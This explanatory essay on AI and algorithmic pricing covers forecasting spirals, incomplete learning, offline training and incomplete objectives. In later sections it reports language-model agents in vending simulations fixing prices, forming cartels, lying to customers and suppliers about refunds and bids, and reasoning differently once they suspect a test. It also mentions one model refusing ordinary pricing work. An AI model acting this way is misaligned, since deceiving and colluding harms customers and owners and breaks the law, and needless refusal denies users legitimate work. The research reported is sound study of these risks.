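On the first flight, 40 flexible travellers take the discount seats. The other 30 pay the full fare, as do the 20 travellers who always would, so the airline makes 50 full-fare sales. The software had forecast 60, so it lowers its forecast and releases ten more discount seats. Ten more flexible travellers then pay $200 instead of $400, and the forecast falls again. By the fifth flight, the software forecasts 20 full-fare sales, the airline makes exactly 20, and the forecasts stay correct from then on. But if the airline had offered no discounts, all 90 travellers would have paid the full fare, for a total of $36,000. Starting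 without discounts would only have delayed the decline. After 90 full-fare sales, the software would have kept back 90 seats and released ten at a discount, and full-fare sales would have begun to fall.

A conference paper by the same team under the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), has a more realistic simulation, with random demand and a discount fare at 70 per cent of the full one. The best policy reserves 95 of 100 seats for the full fare. A manager whose model leaves out flexible customers would reserve 70, which still does fairly well. But when the simulated manager started at 100 and adjusted the number after each flight's sales, the number of reserved seats sank to the worst possible value in all ten runs shown. By the example's figures, the best policy earns about as much per flight as 96 full fares, keeping the number at 70 earns about 91, and adjusting it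 after each flight ends up earning about 71.

Better forecasting does not prevent this spiral. Airlines know that sales understate demand once a plane is full, and they have methods for estimating how many customers they turned away. Kleywegt and colleagues let the manager count everyone who arrived after the last seat had gone, and found that the spiral could still occur. The count still missed people who were on the plane with discount tickets. The 2004 paper says that some practitioners know the effect, but it gives no figures from a real airline, so the effect's cost is hard to estimate.

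Customers can also deliberately feed a program misleading data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a result by Liu and colleagues about software that predicts what each buyer will pay from information the buyer can alter at some cost. If the software treats that information as accurate, buyers alter it to look poorer or less keen, and the software charges too little. More data doesn't fix this, because buyers adapt to whatever rule the software uses. The remedy is to charge some buyers random prices, which gives those buyers no reason to alter their information.

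### Why a program may stop learning too early

A program can settle on the wrong price even with the right kind of demand model and honest customers. Suppose the mug shop's agent refits a straight line to its sales every week and charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right. After a few unlucky weeks, the line predicts 50 sales at $12 and none at $18, so the agent charges $12, halfway between the $6 cost and $18.

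On the true demand curve, the shop also sells 50 mugs a week at $12, so sales match the forecast and the agent has no reason to change its line or its price. The shop earns $300 a week instead of $400. The agent can also get stuck at a price that is too low. A line with 150 sales at $8 and none at $10 makes $8 look best, and the shop does sell 150 mugs at $8. For every price between $6 and $14, there is a wrong line that makes that price look best and correctly predicts sales at that price.

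Researchers call this incomplete learning. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, trace it to a lack of variation in prices. A seller learns how customers respond to price by comparing sales at different prices, as in the two weeks of mug sales. If an agent always charges the price it currently estimates is best, its price changes less each week. Each week then adds less information about the slope of the demand curve, so an early error can last indefinitely.

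Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied the simplest case, in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. If the curves cross at some price, the seller cannot tell from sales at that price which one is correct. In the version published in 2012, they proved that under mild assumptions, a seller who always charges the price it currently thinks is best will end up either at the best price or at the price where the curves cross, where it never learns the best price. Both outcomes have a positive probability.

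A stuck seller loses the same amount every week, so the mug shop's losses reach $5,200 after a year and $20,800 after four. Keskin and Zeevi prove that if a seller experiments enough, its total loss can grow only with the square root of time, so the loss doubles when the number of weeks quadruples. If the seller already knows its average sales at its usual price, the loss can grow even more slowly, with the logarithm of time. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) found the same contrast in simulations of a company that pays electricity customers to use less. Without experiments, the price the company offered quickly settled on a wrong value and its losses grew steadily. Small random changes to the price were enough to restore learning.

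Keskin and Zeevi describe other ways to build in price experiments. One method charges a few fixed test prices at the start of each cycle and the best guess for the rest, with cycles that grow longer over time. Another forbids prices too close to the uninformative ones. They also cite a 2003 Boston Consulting Group report which found that pricing executives usually did not experiment, though it is too old to show what executives do now.

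Sellers whose best price depends on how much stock is left can avoid the trap without trying, because that price keeps changing and so supplies the missing variation. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) reports this effect for software that manages both advertising and sales. In its simulations, always acting on the current best guess worked well as long as the software kept buying advertising. When it stopped, it received no more data about clicks and the trap returned. According to *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, shifts in demand over time can also free a stuck program, as can discarding old data.

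Incomplete learning explains prices that stay somewhat wrong for years better than it explains absurd ones. A program stays stuck only while sales match its forecast, and at an absurdly high price they usually don't. In the earlier table, the agent that recommended $126 for a mug forecast sales of about seven a week. A few weeks without a sale would correct that estimate, provided the agent refits its curve to the new data.

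Experiments can also reduce earnings, because a program that has little data on demand may spend a long time testing prices that are far too high. Rawat simulated this with ten possible prices and 2,500 customers. One program estimated demand separately at each price and used Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of demand from the range consistent with the data and charges the best price for that estimate. When the best price was low, this program earned 83.6 per cent of what the best price would have earned. Programs that linked demand at neighbouring prices and assumed it never rises with price earned about 98 per cent.

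Thompson sampling also worked in a five-week trial on Walmart.com, where Ganti and colleagues (2018) used it to price about 5,000 items. Rawat reports that revenue per item rose by a statistically significant amount compared with a program that did not experiment. Their demand model had only one unknown number for each item, its elasticity, and assumed from the start that this was above 1.

### Training on past sales alone

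Companies often don't want software to experiment on their customers, so they train a reinforcement learner on records of past sales. The learner never sets a price during training. This avoids losing money on bad experiments, but it also means the learner can't correct its mistakes by trying a price and seeing how customers respond.

A reinforcement learner that plans ahead values each price by adding this week's profit to the highest value it has estimated for any price next week. Suppose the mug shop has only ever charged $9, $10 and $11. The learner's statistical model still estimates a profit for $30, and it happens to estimate $600 a week when the true figure is zero. When the learner values a $10 price this week, it adds the $600 it expects from charging $30 next week and gets $1,000 over two weeks instead of $800. The same error then enters its estimate for the week before, and for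 each earlier week.

The learner picks out its own overestimates and then trains on them, which adds a feedback loop to the optimizer's curse. In a live shop, it would eventually charge $30, sell nothing and cut its estimate. But the sales records contain no week at $30, so nothing in them contradicts the $600 estimate, and the learner recommends $30 when training ends.

In *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2022) trained a pricing program on records of about 200,000 approved car-loan applications to an American online lender, with the interest rate as the price. The program used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of prices that are rare in the records. It recommended cutting the average rate from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent, and they estimated that profit would rise by about 21 per cent. When they removed the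 penalty on rare prices, the program overvalued those prices, its recommended rates varied widely, and its estimated profit fell so far that they judged it unable to learn a useful policy.

Khraishi and Okhrati judged those rates with a fitted demand model, not by offering them to borrowers. When they tried other demand models, the estimated gain ranged from 5 to 24 per cent. The conventional approach, which chooses the best price on a fitted demand curve, had an estimated gain of 34 per cent when judged by the same type of model that had picked the prices, but a loss of up to 7 per cent under other models. So the cautious learner's advantage was more its consistency across demand models than a higher expected profit.

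Rawat ran a more recent experiment in a simulated shop, where he could calculate the best possible result exactly. The shop had 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods at one of ten prices, and paid a $2 penalty for each item left over. Seven learners trained on 500 simulated sales seasons in which an earlier pricing policy had charged mostly sensible prices and some random ones.

| Type of learner | Share of the best possible result |
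|---|---|
| Imitates past prices | 96.8% |
| Penalises or avoids unfamiliar prices (three methods) | 91.8–92.6% |
| No protection against overvaluation | 24.7% |

Two further learners, which imitated past prices but aimed for seasons with high revenue, did about as well as plain imitation.

Rawat attributes the 24.7 per cent to overvalued prices, but his results suggest that missing data is only part of the cause. When he made the earlier policy almost random, so that the records covered every price, the unprotected learner still earned no more than 27 per cent. He had deliberately left out a standard device for stabilising training, which he says would reduce the problem but not remove it. Plain imitation succeeded, but the earlier policy it copied was already close to the best one. If a company's old prices were bad, imitation would reproduce them.

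Rawat cites a proof that if a shop's records lack the prices the best policy would charge, no learning algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the old policy. Records can also be incomplete at prices the shop has charged. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) points out that when a product sells out, the data do not show how many more customers wanted it. Companies still train pricing systems on such records. *AIGP* (2026) describes a language-model pricing system for online shopping that learns to estimate long-term value from more than 5 million steps in six months of a live system's records. Its designers took 60 per cent of the data from the best-performing sales histories and 40 per cent from more varied cases to widen the coverage.

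The caution that prevents overvaluation can also reduce profit. In Khraishi and Okhrati's tests with simulated borrowers, the cautious learner earned about 91 per cent of the best possible profit when demand was simple, because it stayed too close to the old rates. A correctly specified demand model earned nearly 100 per cent. If a company retrains such a learner on the sales it produces, the new records again cover mostly familiar prices, and the learner can get stuck as the mug shop did at $12.

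## What does a profit signal leave out?

A pricing agent can avoid every mistake described so far and still choose a price that its owner would reject. Suppose a hardware store has 40 snow shovels, which it normally sells for $15. After a heavy snowfall, 70 people want one at that price, and each $1 increase reduces that number by six. The store's agent has an accurate demand curve and charges $20, the price at which 40 people still want one. The store takes in $800 instead of $600, and no other price would have brought in more.

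Suppose each regular customer is worth $50 a year in profit. If five regulars resent the $20 price enough to shop elsewhere for a year, the store loses $250 to gain $200. The loss appears as slightly lower sales of paint and screws over the following months, not in the morning's takings. An agent that refits its demand curves to those sales will attribute the drop to weaker demand for those products.

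Lost customers and a damaged reputation eventually reduce profit, but the loss appears too late, or on the wrong product, to be linked to the price that caused it. Fairness and law matter even when ignoring them doesn't reduce profit. An owner may not want to profit from an emergency even if no customer would ever hold it against the store, and a price-fixing agreement is illegal however profitable it is. Measuring profit over a longer period would help with lost customers, but it would give the agent no reason to obey the law beyond the expected cost of a fine.

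### Snow shovels and a siege

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked members of the public in Canada by telephone about a nearly identical case. A hardware store had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people who answered, 82 per cent called this unfair or very unfair.

People did not object to every increase. In another question, a shortage raised the wholesale price of lettuce by 30 cents a head, and a grocer raised the shelf price by the same amount. 79 per cent found this acceptable. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people think customers are entitled to the usual terms and sellers to their usual profit, so a seller may pass on a higher cost but may not exploit higher demand. A higher cost and a lower elasticity both raise the most profitable price,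 so a profit signal gives the agent no reason to treat them differently.

People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a telephone interview, so these answers don't show how many customers would actually leave. But retailers seem to take the risk seriously. According to the Associated Press, researchers who tracked prices at one grocery chain found "virtually no surge pricing" after it introduced electronic shelf labels, even though such labels make surge pricing easy. Modern Retail's *Pricing tactics come under scrutiny in the age of AI* reports that Walmart's chief executive has promised that the company will not vary prices by customer or time of day.

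On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney, and many people nearby tried to leave at once. Uber's surge pricing, which multiplies fares when passengers outnumber drivers, raised them to about four times the normal level, with a minimum of A$100. Uber at first defended the higher fares as a way to bring more drivers into the area. After a public outcry, it made rides out of the centre free, refunded passengers who had already paid, and later apologised for not stopping the surge sooner.

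The software had correctly detected a shortage of cars, but it used only data on requests and drivers, which look much the same during a hostage crisis as at the end of a concert.

Many economists would defend both prices. At $15, 70 people want 40 shovels, so the last 30 to arrive go without. At $20, the shovels go to the people willing to pay most for them, and someone who only wanted a spare leaves it for a neighbour. The higher price also makes it worthwhile to drive a van-load over from a town without snow.

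Uber's records support part of this argument. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (2015), by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, two of whom worked for Uber, compares a sold-out concert in New York with a New Year's Eve when the surge software failed for 26 minutes. After the concert, higher fares drew in more drivers, and nearly everyone who requested a ride got one. During the failure, waiting times rose and far fewer requests ended in a ride.

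But the two benefits don't always come together. On the morning after the storm, the store has 40 shovels whatever it charges, so until a van brings more, a higher price affects only who gets them and how much the store earns. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a A$100 fare deters people with little money more reliably than it deters people who are in little danger. In Sydney, Uber eventually charged passengers nothing but continued to pay drivers the higher rate, which kept the incentive to supply more cars but gave up rationing by price. A pricing agent that controls only the fare could not have done this.

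### When an agent trades away what nobody counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of an objective does serious damage. Their model describes the world by several attributes, such as profit, goodwill and legal safety, and the owner wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The owner gives the agent an objective that rises with some attributes and omits the rest, and the agent improves its score step by step for as long as it can.

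If the agent's adjustments settle down, every attribute missing from its score provably ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the agent has stopped while the shop still has some goodwill left. The agent could give up a little more goodwill, use the freed resources to gain a little more profit, and score higher, so it had no reason to stop. How much the owner cares about goodwill makes no difference, because the agent's score doesn't include it.

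A small example, adapted from theirs about recommending online content, shows the effect on the owner. Suppose a shop measures profit and goodwill in points, and the squares of the two numbers can add up to at most 100. The owner wants the largest possible total. The agent maximises profit alone, starting from 2 points.

| Profit | Goodwill | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
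| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the agent makes the owner better off, since the shop had more goodwill than it needed. If the owner checked when profit reached 5 points, the agent would seem to be working well. By the end, the owner is worse off than at the start, even though profit kept rising.

The damage here is limited because goodwill cannot fall below zero. A second theorem covers cases in which the damage has no limit. Its main condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad for the owner. (Formally, for any level of utility, the set of possible states that give the owner at least that much must be compact.) This tends to hold when each extra point of profit matters less to the owner than the last or requires giving up more of something else. If at least one ignored attribute can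 also fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the owner's utility below any given level.

These assumptions often fail when the agent controls only prices. The mug shop's profit peaks at $10, and above that a higher price reduces both profit and goodwill, so the agent stops there and does no further damage to goodwill. The theorem assumes the agent can keep trading goodwill for profit. That is more realistic when customers have nowhere else to go, as in a storm or a siege, because profit then keeps rising up to a higher price. It is also more realistic when the agent handles refunds, supplier contracts and messages to competitors as well as prices, because it has many more ways to make that trade.

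The result also concerns the end point of optimisation, so an agent that stops early may do no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation for this kind of problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other ways to avoid harm. If the agent cannot change the ignored attributes, a suitably chosen objective makes every gain in its score a real gain for the owner. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange because the list of things to protect is long and partly unknown. The owner can also benefit by regularly revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, provided the agent changes things slowly between revisions and never destroys value for no gain. Without that last assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

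### Twenty models with a vending machine

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested whether real software makes these trades, which a theorem cannot show. They worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, and used 20 commercially available language models. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each model managed a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. Each model started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks, and had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer complaints. In some runs a model operated alone, and in others four competed in one market and could email each other.

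The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit, without telling them either to break legal or ethical rules or to follow them. Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation between products or by inventing company policies. Others fixed prices with competitors. Three of them formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price.

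The refunds also show how agents can neglect a value that the profit signal leaves out when upholding it adds a cost that the signal includes. Agents paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking about a complaint cost money. Their reasoning logs show that they moved from weighing each refund to dismissing most of them, often without reading the details. Nobody had given them a reason to treat customers badly, only a reason to save the time that fair treatment took.

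Soltes says that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to maximise profit. The logs support the weaker claim that the agents connected these actions with profit, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour. The working paper is still under peer review, and the Gazette's account does not break the misconduct down by model, so it is unclear how common the misconduct was.

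### Andon Labs' Arena

Andon Labs has run its own version of the competition, Vending-Bench Arena, on successive models. The models operate rival vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other, and each is meant to make more money than the others. In its Vending-Bench tests, Andon Labs tells a model to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year, which is blunter than the instructions most companies would write.

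The results vary widely between models. According to an Andon Labs report described by Inc., Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices, lied to suppliers and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer in the same tests and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. By May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 engaged in only one of these practices, price-fixing, and did so less often than earlier models.

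The next model lost some of that improvement. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs and was the only one to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

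In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it anyway under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Despite its cartels, it finished the competition behind both rivals.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own to $2.14 once the others had agreed (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals, invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending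 Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 4.6 had also earned more than rival models while engaging in misconduct. But GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while paying every refund, and Fable 5 lost despite its cartels, so these results don't show that cheating makes an agent profitable.

It is unclear how well this behaviour predicts the treatment of real customers, partly because some models realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson raised this problem in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). The test may show only how an agent behaves when it believes that nobody can get hurt. A model that suspects a test could also behave better than usual.

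Real deployments have so far gone wrong in a different way. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let an older model run a small shop with real customers, it sold goods at a loss and let employees talk it into discounts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. That model was much weaker than the ones in the Arena, so its generosity is a poor guide to how they would behave. The simulations are good evidence that current models can find these strategies and that an instruction to maximise profit does not rule them out. They don't reliably show how often a company would encounter such strategies, especially if its instructions forbade price-fixing and told the agent to pay valid refunds.

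### High prices without an agreement

Sol had to send an email to set its price floor, and a company could search for such emails. But agents can also keep prices high without sending messages. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied simulated sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and sellers with equal prices share them. Economic theory predicts that in a single round, competition will push the price down to marginal cost, because anyone charging more would lose every customer to a slightly cheaper rival. Most of the conventional learning programs they tested ended up near that price, although some needed millions of rounds.

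Language-model agents left customers with very different shares of the gains from trade, depending on how the researchers set them up. In one version, the agent chose a price every round after reading a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. Its prompt emphasised profit, in wording adapted from earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues. When two such agents competed, customers kept only 15 per cent of the gains, and the sellers took the rest as profit. In another version, the agent read a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds, without seeing its rival's prices, and assigned a probability to each of several possible prices. The program then drew each round's price from those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, customers kept 95 per cent of the gains.

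Bichler and colleagues changed the differences one at a time to find out which mattered, in a market where the products were not identical. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. Combining all the changes removed most of the gap. Each version had only five runs and some varied widely, so these effect sizes are rough.

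The agents' written notes suggest how they kept prices up. Agents that read the full record often reasoned that undercutting would earn more now but lead the rival to cut its price later. The researchers treat these notes as a trace of behaviour, not as a reliable account of what the model computed. In one run, an agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price. A tie counts as a sale, so the program kept raising its price, the agent followed, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, where they stayed for the rest of the run.

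Such prices can collapse when a competitor keeps undercutting them. One conventional program that learned from its rival's prices stayed a step or two below the language-model agent's price and earned 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell. Adding competitors doesn't guarantee a collapse. In a single run with four agents that read the full record, all four settled at the highest allowed price and shared the profit equally. Hiding information doesn't always prevent high prices either. In a market with one agent of each kind, the agent that could not see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and raised its own price.

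None of these prices would look strange in a shop. Suppose two shops sell identical mugs that cost them $6, to customers who would pay up to $10. If customers keep 15 per cent of the gains from trade, the price is $9.40, and if they keep 95 per cent, it is $6.20. A manager would see that $9.40 covered the cost, matched the shop across the street and was close to last week's price. Comparing it with those two prices wouldn't show that it was too high, because they are high for the same reason. The $2.15 floor on a $1.50 drink is just as hard to recognise as too high. Each price is too high only compared with the price competition would have produced, which nobody in the market has seen.

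Different pricing behavior can also produce the same average price. Two agents might never change their prices, or they might take turns undercutting each other and then return to a high price. Bichler and colleagues therefore argue that regulators need records of individual transactions over time. Reading an agent's prompt isn't enough, because the same model can compete hard or keep prices high depending on the information it receives.

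### What the law limits

Competition law in the United States, the European Union and Britain forbids competitors to agree on prices, even when software carries out the agreement. Sol's email would be strong evidence of a violation if two real companies' agents had exchanged it. These rules generally do not cover two programs that respond to each other's public prices without communicating, and Bichler and colleagues avoid calling their results collusion because of the word's legal meaning. It is also unclear who should be held responsible when an agent does break the law. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the simplest answer is the managers who oversee it, but that a manager who had to watch every decision would lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

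Newer American rules mostly concern personal data. In August 2026, the FTC proposed an enforcement policy warning companies that they may break consumer protection law if they use personal data to set individual prices without saying so. The policy, which is still a proposal, targets concealment and does not limit prices. The Associated Press reports that Maryland and New Jersey have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set grocery prices, with exceptions for some loyalty discounts and promotions, and that Connecticut's law covers more kinds of shop. Modern Retail describes Maryland's law more broadly, as a ban on dynamic pricing in grocery stores. Such a ban would also apply to a supermarket that used no personal data but raised the price of ice cream for everyone on a hot day.

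Older consumer law can also apply to some pricing software. California prosecutors sued Target in 2022, alleging that its app displayed lower prices before shoppers entered a store and raised them once they were inside. Target denied basing prices on a customer's data or behaviour, but paid $5 million to settle and accepted a ban on using location tracking to raise prices.

Most American states also have price-gouging laws, which typically limit price increases on essential goods during a declared emergency. If nobody has declared one, the hardware store that charges every customer $20 for a snow shovel probably breaks none of these rules.

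## Do language-model agents know what a reasonable price is?

The demand models described earlier contain no information about what a mug is, so nothing in their calculations flags $126 as a strange price for one. A language model has an advantage here because its training text includes advertisements for mugs, reviews of them and complaints about their prices. Most current models will give a sensible range if asked what a travel mug sells for. Setting the price in a particular shop also requires other information, most of which is unpublished.

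### Three kinds of knowledge

A seller setting a price wants to know what similar goods usually sell for, what its own customers will pay today, and what the unit cost it. The earlier formula for the best price uses only the last two, as the elasticity and the marginal cost. The usual price is only a clue to them. If most shops pay about $6 for a mug and have similar customers, their prices will have settled near $10, and a newcomer can do well by copying them.

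Copying fails when the shop is unusual. If the supplier has raised its price to $11 since the model's training ended, an agent that charges the usual $10 loses a dollar on every mug. Or suppose the shop is in an airport, where customers have few alternatives and the elasticity is 1.5. The most profitable price is then $18, and charging $10 gives up about a fifth of the possible profit.

Training on text mainly helps a model learn what a product usually sells for. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text in a large collection, much of it from the web. Web pages contain many prices, and a model predicts those prices better if it has learned what things sell for. But few pages show how many mugs a shop sold at each price, and a shop's invoices are rarely on the web.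 An agent has to get those facts from the shop's records, from the supplier or by trying out prices.

Language models are unusually well suited to pricing second-hand goods, because the owner has already paid for the item and mostly wants to know what similar ones sell for. Fish and colleagues note that Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for used goods in China, has adopted a generative AI pricing tool, and they also list the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic. An airline's best fare, by contrast, depends on how many seats are left and who is still looking for one, and the airline can learn this only from its own bookings.

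### Asking a model to play the customer

Companies normally learn what customers will pay by asking them or selling to them, and both are slow. Some companies now ask a language model instead. They describe an invented shopper by details such as age and income, ask for the most that shopper would pay, and repeat this for many invented shoppers. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) names ten firms that sell customer research based on language models, including the polling company Ipsos. If the answers matched those of real people, a shop could draw its demand curve before selling anything.

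*AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a *Journal of Marketing Analytics* study in which Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger tested this on four consumer products. Human participants stated the most they would pay, knowing that a randomly drawn price could decide whether they bought the product. In the usual version of this method, people buy at the drawn price only if it is no higher than the price they stated. Their best strategy is to tell the truth, because overstating could make them pay too much and understating could make them miss a good deal. Oetzel and Maiberger then had OpenAI's GPT models answer as simulated shoppers with the same characteristics as the participants.

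The simulated shoppers' average was about 86 per cent above the human average for a chocolate product, but only about 3 per cent above it for a glass bottle. They also overvalued the other product that people buy mainly for pleasure, and undervalued a set of earplugs.

An error as large as the one for chocolate would leave the mug shop with no sales. If every customer's limit were overestimated by 86 per cent, the estimated demand curve would reach zero at $26 instead of $14. An agent using that curve would forecast a weekly profit of about $1,350 and charge $16, which is more than any customer would pay.

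The result for the bottle is less reassuring than it looks, because the model's individual answers were spread differently from the human ones and led to different prices. For example, suppose a mug costs a shop $6 and ten customers would each pay at most $10 for it. The best price is $10, which earns a profit of $40. If a model instead simulates five shoppers who would pay $16 and five who would pay $4, their average is also $10, but the best price for this group is $16, with a forecast profit of $50. A shop that charged $16 would sell nothing, because none of the ten real customers would pay that much.

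*Leaving Insight to Digital Twins* (Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) found a different distortion, in which simulated respondents varied less than real people. When simulated shoppers are too alike, estimated demand stays high until the price nears the average of the most they would pay, then drops steeply. A price just below that average therefore looks safer than it is. The simulated respondents also overrated well-known brands, which is consistent with the idea that models learn about products from how people write about them, since people write far more about famous brands.

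The models' errors may come partly from how researchers prompt them. Some of Oetzel and Maiberger's prompts gave the models a price range that the human participants had not seen. Removing it changed the estimates substantially but did not bring them consistently closer to the human answers. The researchers also used different GPT versions for different products, so their results cannot show that chocolate is harder to judge than bottles. According to Fulda University of Applied Sciences' *Two contributions by Prof Dr Sebastian Oetzel* (2026), a related paper by the same two researchers reports similar results from two university experiments, in which AI estimates exceeded what people would really pay.

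Other researchers are more optimistic. Brand, Ngwe and Israeli, in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, asked models each survey question dozens of times and concluded that their estimates of willingness to pay were realistic and comparable to those from human studies. Training a model further on answers from earlier surveys improved its estimates for new features of a familiar product, but not for new kinds of product or new groups of customers, where a shop would most want a simulation because it has no sales records.

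*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports good results from changing the question so that the model answers in words. A program then converts each answer into a rating by comparing its meaning with that of reference answers. The ratings tracked real people's intention to buy fairly well, including differences by age and income. But predicting whether people like a product is easier than predicting how many fewer would buy it at a higher price.

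The second question is about cause and effect, and *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* argues that a good answer depends heavily on how the simulation is designed. For example, a model told that a travel mug costs $30 may assume it is better than a $10 one and predict that people would happily pay the difference. The effect of price is again confounded, as with the December mugs, because the assumed quality changes too.

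Simulated shoppers' answers are sometimes close to those of real shoppers, but a seller cannot tell for which products without asking real people. Oetzel and Maiberger recommend doing this before using simulated answers to set a price. It means collecting the data that the simulation was meant to replace, though a small human survey may be enough to correct a large simulated one.

### One seller with its own records

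Fish and colleagues tested nearly the opposite situation. Their agents received cost and sales data but could make little use of general knowledge about prices, because the instructions described the goods only as "a product". The researchers also multiplied all costs and prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case a model handled some amounts better than others.

Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round the model read the unit cost, the prices, sales and profits of up to 100 earlier rounds, and the notes it had written in the round before. It was never shown the demand curve. The prompt also discouraged prices above a ceiling, which was set well above any profitable price. The model then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price.

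When a unit costs $1 and there is no competitor, the demand curve used in the paper makes the best price about $1.80. At that price the seller sells 69 of a possible 100 units and earns $55. The researchers gave five models three runs each, in December 2023 and January 2024:

| Model | Runs with usable answers | Runs that settled on a price | Runs that settled near the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
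| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Instant | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 earned at least 99 per cent of the best possible profit in 96 per cent of the rounds after the hundredth. On this demand curve, that means pricing within about six cents of $1.80. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in all three runs, much as the mug shop did at $12. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs, writing in one that detailed pricing advice could manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers.

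Each model had only three runs, and all five models are from 2023 or earlier, so the failures are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4's success is more informative, because it shows that even an old model could find a good price for an unnamed product if somebody supplied the cost and the sales figures. The task was easier than running a shop, because a given price always sold the same number of units. It was also long, since the first hundred rounds would take nearly two years at one price change a week.

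In a further test in June 2024, GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round. Without its notes, the model could still read the record of prices and profits, but it had to work out its conclusions again each time.

### Two sellers and a change of wording

When a seller has a competitor, a good price depends on what the competitor does. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents sell similar products, again with a unit cost of $1. In ordinary competition, where neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, both would charge $1.47. A single company that owned both products would charge $1.92 for each. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other contact, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating.

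Both agents had the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, followed by one of two endings. The first ending was an instruction to explore different strategies but avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged riskier experiments and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The researchers ran each version 21 times.

Prices ended up above the competitive level with both endings. They averaged $1.69 with the second ending and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above $1.92. Profits with the first ending were close to the highest the two sellers could have made together. The pattern held when demand changed randomly and when the two products differed in quality.

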